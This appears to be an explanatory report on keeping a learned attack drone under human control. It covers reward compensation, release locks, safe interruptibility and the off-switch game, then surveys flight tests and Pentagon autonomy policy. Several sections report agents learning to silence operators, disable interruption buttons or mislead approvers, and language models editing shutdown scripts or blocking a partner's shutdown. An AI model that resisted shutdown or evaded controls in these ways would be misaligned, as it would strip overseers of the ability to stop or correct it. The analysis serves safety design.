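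Compensation for a refused attack can be too high or too low. Suppose a successful attack earns 10 points but only 80% succeed, so each attack earns 8 points on average. If each refusal earns 10 points, seven approved attacks and three refusals earn 86 points, while ten attacks without an operator earn 80. Training would then favour provoking refusals, for instance by proposing hospitals as targets. If each refusal earned only 5 points, the software would earn 71 points by obeying the operator, so training would again favour silencing them.

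Even the right amount of compensation only makes the agent indifferent between obeying the operator and silencing them, so a small penalty elsewhere can make silencing the better choice again. For example, if the agent loses a point for every minute in the air and each answer takes a minute, it loses 10 points waiting for ten answers. Designers could combine compensation with a penalty for harming the operator. Once obeying earns 100 points, a 20-point penalty is enough in the basic example, and it no longer has to grow with the number of refusals.

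*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes giving an interrupted agent false inputs, as if it were still acting in the world and collecting rewards. This might work in training, but on a real mission the drone would have to return to accurate inputs afterwards. Otherwise, it could act as if it had destroyed a missile site that the operator had refused to let it strike, and fly into the site's range.

### A lock outside the learned software

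A release lock is a hard constraint, a separate program or electrical switch that keeps each weapon on the aircraft until an approval for that target arrives. The agent has no action that can open the lock, so it gains nothing by silencing the operator, and the designer doesn't have to guess how large a penalty to set.

The lock should match each approval to one target and reject it once it has been used or has expired. If the lock accepted any approval from the past ten minutes, the agent could ask to attack an uncontroversial site, get approval, and then fire at a site the human had refused. Training would favour this because the strike would still earn the same 30 points.

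Designers should also include the lock in the training simulator. An agent that trained without it may have learned to cut the radio link at the start of a mission. If the lock were then fitted for real flights, the drone couldn't attack anything, but it would still cut the link, and the operator couldn't redirect it. A lock on weapons also doesn't stop the aircraft from crashing into something.

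The agent can still earn a reward of 100 by misleading the operator, because the lock can confirm that someone said yes but not that the person saw accurate information. Having a separate program choose the images and show the surroundings of every target could partly fix this. Enforcing consent also has the military drawback described earlier, that an enemy can protect the site by jamming the link.

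### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Another approach changes how the agent learns from a refusal. Orseau, of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Armstrong, of Oxford University, wanted to let a human interrupt an agent repeatedly during training without teaching it to prevent or seek interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work, so the robot has more incentive to stay indoors, although the designer wanted the outdoor work done first.

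Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. For the drone, a refusal would replace "fire" with "hold". The effect on training depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

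Suppose the best next action is an attack worth 10 points, but three times in ten the operator replaces it with a hold worth nothing. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning's estimate of the situation's value stays at 10, while Sarsa's falls to 7. Sarsa, unlike Q-learning, will therefore learn to take a detour worth 8 that avoids the operator.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that it still converges on the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again. The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, so some interruptions must fail during training, although their success rate can approach 100% over time. Sarsa is also safely interruptible if it learns from the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

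"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods, a large group of these, are not safely interruptible unmodified, though a simple change sometimes helps. Proximal policy optimisation, which RAND's researchers used in their SEAD study, is a policy-gradient method, so the guarantee for Q-learning does not apply to it.

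The theory also assumes that the designer has written a correct reward function. In the toy example, the function is wrong because it gives the agent 10 points for a site that the operator has good reason to spare. A safely interruptible agent would learn as if the refusals had never happened and would propose the same three sites on every mission. It would have no reason to attack the operator, but it would also have no reason to stay in contact, so it would fly behind a hill if that were the shortest route.

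### A refusal as information

An agent could instead treat a refusal as evidence that the attack was a bad idea. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot that can take an action worth U to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

First suppose that the robot treats the human's answer as a random event, unrelated to the value of acting, with probability p of permission. Waiting is then worth pU and acting at once is worth U. In the toy example, p is 0.7 and U is 10, so waiting is worth 7 points per site and acting is worth 10, or 70 and 100 over ten sites. For any values of p and U, this robot never does better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

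The result changes if the agent is unsure of U and the human's answer depends on it. Suppose seven sites are worth 10 points each to the commander and three, next to hospitals, are worth minus 10 each, but the agent can't distinguish them. Attacking all ten is worth 70 − 30 = 40 points. Waiting for an operator who answers correctly is worth 70, so the agent gains 30 points by letting the operator refuse.

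Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the advantage of waiting as Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}, where U is the value of the action, π(U) is the probability that the human allows it, and E is the average over what the robot believes about U. They prove that if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive when the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero.

Human error reduces this advantage. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e at every site, waiting is worth 70 − 100e, which exceeds 40 only when e is below 30%. If the operator approves everything without looking, waiting is worth 40, so the agent gains nothing from asking. The paper's example of a poor supervisor is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch.

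Although an overconfident robot is hard to correct, one with too little confidence in its own estimates is of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, to avoid relying on the original's particular distributions, which it describes as typically unrealistic.

The model covers a single decision in which the robot can learn about U only from the human's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather information and then decide for itself. This limitation is serious for a drone, which has its own sensors and makes many decisions on one mission. An agent trained on a fixed 10 points per site also has no uncertainty about what a site is worth, so it gets none of the benefit. To use the idea, designers would have to train the agent to infer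 the commander's aims from refusals, and no published SEAD agent appears to do this.

### Whether the agent needs a concept of an operator

Full Fact notes that several specialists in defence and AI told the BBC they were very sceptical of the first reports of Hamilton's talk. There is good technical reason for scepticism, because a narrow flight policy has no concept of an operator or a chain of command and can't reason that someone's refusals are lowering its score. If the simulation includes no way to silence the operator, the policy can't invent one.

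But an agent can learn by trial and error that an action earns reward without understanding why. Leike and colleagues tested this with an "off-switch" problem. The agent has to cross a small warehouse to a goal worth 50 points, losing one point per step. The direct route passes through a square where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the run ends. A longer route crosses a button that disables the interruption.

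*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the problem and reports the scores. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the agent isn't interrupted, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. In the original version, a run lasts at most 100 steps, so an interrupted agent ends with about −100 points. The direct route therefore averages about −29 points, compared with 38 for pressing the button.

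One of the two algorithms, A2C, learned to press the button. Its network was tiny, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and its input was a grid of numbers showing what was on each square. The input contained no information about what an interruption was or who wanted it. The other algorithm, Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong had predicted, but only after a small change made it learn from the action actually taken.

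The experiment counters the claim that an agent must understand its operator before it can learn to escape control, but it doesn't show that a SEAD agent would do so. The researchers deliberately placed the button on a grid no larger than ten squares by ten, where an agent moving at random soon finds it. A simulated battle is far larger, and a competent builder may not include any equivalent of the button.

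Testers could check a simulator by training two sets of agents, one with an operator who refuses three sites in ten and one with an operator who never refuses. If only the first set attacked the operator or lost contact unusually often, the refusals would be the likely cause. No air force appears to have published such a comparison. A negative result wouldn't prove that the simulator is free of the problem, a limit that Leike and colleagues also acknowledge in their own tests.

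### Whether current AI systems accept being stopped

Most recent shutdown experiments have used language models, which produce text and can run commands on a computer. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* describes one set of tests in which researchers gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them halfway through that continuing to the next problem would trigger a shutdown. In some runs the shutdown went ahead, while in others the models interfered with the shutdown script and carried on.

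TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports on tests by Palisade Research, an American group, of models available in 2025. Most complied with instructions to shut down, but Grok 4 and GPT-o3 sometimes resisted even after the researchers clarified the instructions. Resistance was more common when they told a model that it would never run again. Palisade had no robust explanation but suspected that the way developers train the models was the cause.

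AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), relying on the German newspaper Bild, describes a more recent experiment in which researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford told AI agents to supervise a partner system and switch it off if necessary. In 38.3% of cases, the agents tried to prevent the shutdown, for instance by altering the script that would carry it out. This account is third-hand, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

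One objection is that the instructions conflict, and a model that is told to finish its problems and is then told of a shutdown may be giving priority to the first order. Psychologist Peter J. Marshall, whose article Digi24 summarises, describes one experiment in which resistance disappeared once researchers told the model that allowing shutdown took priority over its task. A much larger experiment still found some resistance after the same kind of instruction, and the reason is still unclear.

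Marshall also questions comparisons with survival in nature. A rabbit's body rebuilds and repairs itself, and the rabbit exists only as long as that work continues. Software that alters a shutdown script may look similar, but staying switched on doesn't mean the same thing for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by TRT World, says surviving is a useful step towards many goals, which would explain the behaviour without a comparison to nature. In the toy example, the agent gains from silencing the operator for a similar reason, and its own survival need not earn any points.

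These experiments are weak evidence about a flight policy trained on points, because such a policy doesn't read instructions and learns from simulated missions rather than human writing. They would be much more relevant if an air force used a language model to nominate targets or pass on an operator's refusals. Telling a model to accept shutdown has not worked reliably in every experiment, so a designer would have good reason to keep the release lock outside the model, where the model can't edit it.

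## From simulation to flight and live weapons

A release lock that works in a simulator also has to work on an aircraft, where approvals arrive by radio, wiring can fail and the processor runs other software at the same time. Air forces therefore take software out of simulation in steps. Each step replaces a few more simulated elements with real ones, so engineers have fewer possible causes to check when something goes wrong.

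### Five steps out of the simulator

Programmes differ in the details and publish few of their test plans, but the usual order is roughly this:

| Step | What testers may change | Who can take over | What stops the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flight hardware on the ground | Almost anything, including the agent | Engineers, who can cut the power | A late or wrong command, or a software crash |
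| Flight with a safety pilot | Software between flights, manoeuvres within agreed limits | The pilot on board | The pilot's judgement, or a breach of the agreed altitude or area |
| Uncrewed flight without weapons | Software between flights, after repeating ground tests | A remote operator or an automatic return-home routine | A lost link, an unexpected manoeuvre, or an approach to the edge of the range |
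| Inert weapons, carried and then released | Speed, height and other release conditions, with the software usually fixed | The remote operator, until release | A fault in the weapon's data link, or anyone inside the danger area |
| Live release on a range | Very little after the final rehearsal | The operator until release, and afterwards only if the weapon accepts commands | Any of the above, or a difference from the rehearsal that nobody can explain |

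The ground tests use the hardware-in-the-loop method described earlier for Golden Horde, and they often expose timing problems. In a hypothetical example, an agent that has to send 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds for each. It might need only 5 milliseconds on a desktop computer but 25 on the flight computer when the radar software is also running. Engineers could shrink the agent's network or let it send fewer commands per second, but either change produces a different agent, so the earlier simulation results no longer apply.

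Learned software is harder to change safely than ordinary software. An engineer who corrects one rule in an ordinary program can often work out which behaviour the change affects, but retraining a neural network adjusts numbers that the agent uses in many situations, so fixing one manoeuvre can spoil another. Testers therefore repeat earlier tests after each update. They also usually freeze the agent before a flight so that it doesn't keep learning in the air.

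A safety pilot helps only if there is time to take over. If an aircraft is descending at 150 metres per second and the pilot needs two seconds to notice and react, the aircraft drops 300 metres before recovery starts. Test teams therefore begin at high altitude and far from other aircraft, and allow lower or closer flying once results match their predictions. A cautious pilot may also interrupt a manoeuvre that would have ended safely, which protects the aircraft but leaves the test inconclusive.

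Once nobody is on board, the operator depends on a radio link, and the aircraft needs a rule to follow if that link fails, such as climbing and flying home. Ranges often also require a flight termination system, a separate receiver that lets a safety officer bring the aircraft down inside the range.

Testers can also put real aircraft into a partly simulated fight. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes a Navy demonstration off California on 11 December 2025, in which Hivemind, software made by the company Shield AI, flew two BQM-177A target drones. A virtual F/A-18 directed them to defend patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft. The software had to control real airframes in real flight conditions, but the drones could not collide with the fighter or the enemy aircraft because those were simulated.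 The Navy used target drones because they are cheaper than operational aircraft.

### A simpler program that can override the agent

Run-time assurance means installing a simpler, checked program that overrides the learned agent when the aircraft nears a safety limit. The agent proposes a command many times a second, and a monitor predicts whether the aircraft could follow it and still recover in time. If it could, the command goes through; otherwise, a backup controller flies a fixed recovery manoeuvre and returns control to the agent once the aircraft is safe.

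Suppose a drone must stay above 300 metres and is descending at 100 metres per second. If the monitor and controls need half a second to respond, the drone loses 50 metres. If the backup then accelerates it upwards at 30 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity, the drone loses another v²/2a = 100²/60, or about 167 metres, before it stops descending. The backup therefore has to take over at about 517 metres, or at about 1,067 metres if the drone is descending twice as fast. Designers would add a margin for altimeter errors.

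The F-16 ground-avoidance system that Hamilton helped develop applies the same idea to human pilots. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and, if the pilot has not acted by the last safe moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Engineers can examine a short recovery program far more thoroughly than a neural network. With such a program, the altitude limit holds whatever the agent does, provided that the altimeter works and the aircraft responds as the monitor's designers expected. Limits can also conflict. A drone near both the ground and the edge of the range may be unable to avoid both, so designers have to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

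The method suits limits that a simple program can measure, such as altitude, speed or position on a map, and the release lock works in much the same way. It is much harder to write a simple program that checks whether a targeted building is a hospital, because a program able to judge that would probably be about as complicated as the software it supervised.

Test reports should include how often the backup took over. An agent that completes 100 flights above the minimum altitude may have stayed there without help every time, or the backup may have intervened in 40 of them.

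### AI agents in crewed F-16s

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. AI agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme first flew it in December 2022 at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis : un F-16 de combat piloté par l'intelligence artificielle réussit son vol* (2026) dates the dogfight near Edwards between an X-62A flown by an AI agent and a crewed F-16 to September 2023. When DARPA and the Air Force announced the fight in April 2024, they said that the programme had made 21 test flights since December 2022 and that engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. The two aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off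 the AI, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

The announcement left out who won. Testers had assigned the agent its opponent, and the weapons were simulated, so there was no real release to authorise. The flights are good evidence that a learned agent can manoeuvre hard near a crewed aircraft under supervision, but they involved no ground targets or SEAD. The missile-evading agents from Have Remy later flew on the same aircraft.

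VENOM, which in 2023 was still a plan for six aircraft, extends this work from a one-off test aircraft to standard F-16s. According to *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), a release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the team began simulations in 2024 and spent months on ground tests. In June 2026, pilots flew the modified aircraft to check that it was safe with its new equipment. In July, an agent took control while a pilot in the cockpit monitored it.

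According to DARPA (2026), the pilot can flip a switch to change between human and AI control, and the new equipment leaves the F-16's core software unchanged. That should reduce how much has to be rechecked. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that officials have not disclosed how long the agent flew or which manoeuvres it performed. They have not reported any target or weapon release either.

DARPA next plans to test several agents and then several aircraft together, in fights beyond visual range. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was managing the work, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs and whether people can trust it.

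### Australia's MQ-28

The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia, has fired a missile at a real flying target and dropped a bomb on a ground target. Boeing (2025) announced that in one of the earlier tests without weapons, in June 2025, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, controlled two flying MQ-28s and a simulated third. Boeing later said that the MQ-28 had completed the first four steps of an attack (find, fix, track and target), leaving engage and assess for the next phase.

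The missile firing took place over the Woomera range in South Australia on 8 December 2025, according to FlightGlobal's *From Avalon to Dubai, CCAs steal the spotlight*. Baykar, the Turkish maker of the Kizilelma drone, claimed a similar success ten days earlier.

In Boeing's (2025) account, an operator on the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28 after takeoff. A crewed F/A-18F flying alongside identified and tracked the target, and the three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The missile destroyed the target, which the Australian Department of Defence (2025) identifies as a Phoenix jet drone.

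A crewed fighter had found the target before the MQ-28 fired, and a person had authorised the shot. FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports four human commands, which suggests that the software did nearly all the flying. But the number of commands is a poor measure of human control, because a single command can approve an attack or merely change the aircraft's height. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* says Boeing and the government have not released the full control scheme or the sensor chain used just before launch. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the aircraft would have done if no one had authorised the shot.

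A second weapon test came closer to SEAD. Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report in *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* that an MQ-28 took off from Point Mugu in California and flew to a release position while trying to reduce its exposure to simulated threats. A ground-station operator authorised the attack, and the drone dropped a GBU-39/B Small Diameter Bomb at a ground target before landing by itself. A crewed fighter accompanied it on departure as a safety aircraft. Boeing's video shows technicians loading an inert bomb.

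Most SEAD missions involve reaching a ground target past enemy defences, but Boeing has not disclosed what the Ghost Bat's target was or who selected it. UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drops bomb in US for first time*, relaying a Defense News report, adds that the company did not give the test date or say whether the bomb hit. This type of bomb normally steers itself to coordinates it receives before release. Nothing published suggests that the drone detected and located a radar by itself.

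### The American CCA prototypes

The US Air Force has two CCA prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. According to Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025), the companies run the early tests, followed by independent evaluations at Edwards and operational assessments by a unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The Air Force buys some of the mission software separately, from Collins Aerospace for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI for the YFQ-44A.

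DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), an official release of 15 July, describes the steps leading to the first weapon release. The YFQ-44A first carried inert missiles so that engineers could check its handling. They then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon, and used a simulated environment to confirm that the aircraft followed the operator's commands. Finally, the aircraft fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", which existed only as data.

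*Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) quotes an Air Force spokesperson as saying the missile was inert, so "live fire" here means a real launch, presumably without a live warhead. The firing tested the aircraft's release of the missile, but it couldn't show whether the missile would have hit a real aircraft or whether the drone could tell an enemy from an airliner.

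The most detailed account comes from Anduril's Mark Shushnar, quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). He said that the company's Lattice software "ingested a target track", a human operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired as instructed. His wording suggests that the track came from outside the aircraft.

According to the official release, the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". The release also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements are consistent with a procedure in which a person approves one target and the software handles the rest. But White's phrase could also describe a person approving attacks on any suitable target in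 an area, which would leave the software far more choice. The test involved only one shot at one digital track, so it can't show which arrangement the Air Force will use.

The YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November 2026, at the Navy's China Lake range, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) reports that this target was digital too. Neither account says who authorised the firing or how the aircraft received its target, though the programme's stated rule would require a human decision.

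Neither American firing involved a ground target or SEAD. Trevithick reports that the Air Force wants its first CCAs mainly for air-to-air combat, although his outlet has also covered a fit check of air-to-ground weapons on the YFQ-44A. The Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft in June 2026, a month before the YFQ-44A fired its first missile, so these tests check designs it has already ordered. It plans to buy more than 150 before the end of the decade, according to Indian Defense News, and both types were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December.

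None of the published accounts, American or Australian, describes a weapon test in which the operator refused an attack, withdrew an approval or lost contact just before release. The Air Force may have rehearsed refusals when it checked the operator's commands in simulation, but it has not said so. The public record therefore shows that these aircraft fire once a person approves, but it contains almost no evidence of how reliably they obey a refusal.

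### How flight has differed from simulation

After the X-62A's first AI flights, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, said the team had met no major problems but had seen some differences from the simulated results. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force appears to have published how large the differences were. White said that the YFQ-44A's firing let the Air Force validate its digital models with real data, but gave no results.

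Civilian researchers have been more open. Eivind Bøhn and colleagues trained an agent in simulation to control the pitch and roll of a small fixed-wing drone, then flew it without further training. It performed about as well as a standard autopilot. They found that the transfer worked only if the simulator included a significant delay in the controls and varied the aircraft's dynamics between runs. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second travels 25 metres during an extra tenth of a second of delay, and an agent that reacts to old information may overcorrect, first one way and then the other.

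Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich (2023) measured how a racing drone's real motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's, added those errors to the simulator and continued the drone's training there. The drone then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

An air force can measure the same kind of gap by giving the simulator the commands that the real aircraft received and comparing the two paths. If the simulated drone completes a turn in 12 seconds and the real one takes 13, engineers can correct the model and check it against another flight. They can't do this for an enemy missile crew, because no enemy crew will take part in tests on an American range. Digital targets don't help here either, because they give the drone a ready-made target track, while in SEAD it has to interpret a faint signal that may come from a decoy.

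### What clean simulated runs can prove

Suppose the software completes n simulated missions without an unauthorised release. If the true rate is p per mission and the missions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A thousand clean runs therefore support an upper bound of 0.3%, or three unauthorised releases per 1,000 missions. A bound of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 clean runs. If one of those runs contains an unauthorised release, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 100,000, and testers need about 474,000 runs in total, with no further release, to bring it back to 1 in 100,000. If they fix the fault instead, they have new software and strictly should start counting again.

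At one minute each, 300,000 simulated runs take about 208 days on one computer, or about two days on a hundred. Flight tests can't provide nearly as many trials. Twenty-one flights of unchanged software without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 13% per flight, and the X-62A's software changed repeatedly during its 21 flights. At the same confidence level, a single missile firing without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below 95%.

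The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If testers build 20 scenarios and repeat each one 50 times with little variation, the 1,000 runs provide not much more information than 20 would, and the correct bound may be nearer 14% than 0.3%. Counting each target nomination as a separate trial can mislead in the same way, because a single radio link fault may affect every nomination on a mission.

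The bound applies only to the mix of conditions that testers sampled. If the enemy jams the link in 1% of 1,000 simulated missions, only ten runs involve jamming, and ten runs without a failure support a bound of about 26%. An air force that expects jamming on every sortie should use the 26% bound.

Testers can find faults much more efficiently by concentrating on hard cases, such as cutting the link in the second after a refusal, than by repeating easy missions. But the failure rate in these runs is not the rate in ordinary missions, and converting one into the other requires a good estimate of how often the hard cases occur.

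Even when no simulated run ends in an unauthorised release, the result is only as reliable as the simulator. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a fault in the real release circuit, and that this fault would cause an unauthorised release once in 100 missions. This possibility adds an average risk of 1 in 10,000 per mission, ten times the bound of 1 in 100,000 from 300,000 clean runs. More simulated runs would not reveal a fault that the simulator omits, but if the fault exists, 300 realistic trials of the actual circuit on a test bench would have about a 95% chance of revealing it.

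## The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and what it covers

Test runs without an unauthorised weapon release can show that such releases are rarer than a certain rate, but someone must still decide what rate is low enough for an armed drone in war. The main American policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't set one. It requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, and puts the Pentagon's research and engineering chief in charge of work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

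The directive took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered another update, due in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it as of 4 December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

### What the directive asks of every weapon

The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the word "a flexible term". According to that paper, the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

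The policy requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. In the earlier example, the drone has approval for a 20-kilometre square until 14:30. If it is still searching at 14:31, it must stop or ask the operator. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it can't ask, so it must stop, even if a minute earlier it was allowed to attack unless the operator objected.

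This works only if the drone can tell that it has left its limits. An enemy might use false satellite-navigation signals to lead it 5 km outside the square while its navigation system still shows it inside. The rule also does not prevent mistakes within the limits, such as a strike on a civilian radar at 14:10.

The directive also requires the operator's controls to make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The stated purpose is to let operators make informed decisions about targets. A screen could satisfy much of the wording but still defeat that purpose if it showed too little evidence to judge a target.

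The directive defines "failure" broadly, including human error, jamming and decoys as well as faulty code. Designers have to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, but they don't have to make failures as rare as possible. The directive explicitly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", so a SEAD drone that held fire whenever it had the slightest doubt would be very safe but would not meet the requirement.

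### The AI ethical principles

The directive also applies the Pentagon's five AI ethical principles, which the defence secretary adopted in February 2020. They require people to remain responsible for AI and use it with care (responsible). The department must take steps to minimise unintended bias (equitable), and relevant staff must understand how the technology works (traceable). Each system must have well-defined uses and be tested within them throughout its life (reliable). People must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour (governable).

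The last principle applies most directly to a drone that resists refusals. But the principles are general, so a programme can make a plan for each one without measuring, for example, how often an agent obeys an abort command.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, gives some evidence of how well such principles are followed in practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The survey covered six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo. These tenets grew out of the ethical principles but are not binding. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow them. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone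 would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

The office that helps to teach these guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The survey covered a small sample of ten projects, some at an early stage, and looked at AI tools in general, so it provides little evidence about autonomous weapons in particular. But it is a reason not to assume that a principle written into a policy has changed a programme.

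### No requirement for a human in the loop

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack, although many people believe US policy requires such a "human in the loop", a phrase the directive never uses. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. It says "human judgment over the use of force" means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

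On this reading, approving an area instead of individual radars can count as human judgement. The senior officials who review the weapon would have to decide whether that level of judgement is "appropriate", which would depend on the area, the software's error rate and how many civilians live nearby.

Official statements probably encourage the misunderstanding. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised a network of AI agents that would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Such statements may accurately describe present practice, but they don't describe a limit in the directive.

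The directive allows the US military to field fully autonomous offensive weapons only with permission. Just Security argues that, on a natural reading of the directive, the military does not currently authorise deploying such weapons, but this is true only of deployment without permission. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon office that receives requests for that permission, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

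### Two approvals by senior officials

The permission comes from the senior review that the directive requires for certain autonomous weapons. According to a Pentagon announcement carried by DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, this review is in addition to the testing and reviews that every weapon gets.

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

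For the first approval, officials have to verify that the design allows for human judgement, that the weapon will stay within its limits or stop, and that the way it selects targets accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They also look at safety, cybersecurity, plans for testing and for following the AI principles, and a preliminary legal review.

Before a weapon is fielded, the officials must confirm that tests have assessed it under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Training and controls must have proved adequate for people to exercise judgement over the weapon's use, and lawyers must have finished their review. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

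The officials are supported by a working group from the policy, research, acquisition, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff. Its members must be federal employees or serving members of the military, which excludes contractors. The group can also tell a service whether a planned weapon needs the review. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that the 2012 directive had required a review without explaining how to start one. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was meant as a green light for programme managers, since they now knew which criteria to satisfy. Mary Wareham, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, agreed that it would help their development and objected to it for that reason, saying, "It's not a policy of self-restraint."

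The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last. But the waiver covers only this review, and the directive's separate requirements to test the weapon, allow for human judgement, keep attacks within limits and obtain a legal review still apply.

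### Weapons that don't need the review

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. The Congressional Research Service describes the review as applying to "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", but the directive lists this exemption explicitly.

The directive also exempts from senior review certain defensive weapons that an operator supervises and that attack equipment, not people. These include systems, such as Patriot, that protect bases, ships and crewed aircraft from attacks too fast or too numerous for manual control. Patriot's use in 2003 showed that such a system can still kill the wrong people. The 2023 version extended the exemption to networks in which the weapon is somewhere other than the base it protects. The weapon must still stay within the limits its commander intended, and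 it counts as "operator-supervised" only if its design lets an operator step in before damage becomes unacceptable. The exemption is therefore somewhat narrower than Breaking Defense inferred when it suggested that such a weapon may keep firing if the network fails and no supervisor is on site.

Another exemption, added in 2023, covers supervised weapons that defend drones by attacking equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any shot by a drone in enemy territory could be described as self-defence.

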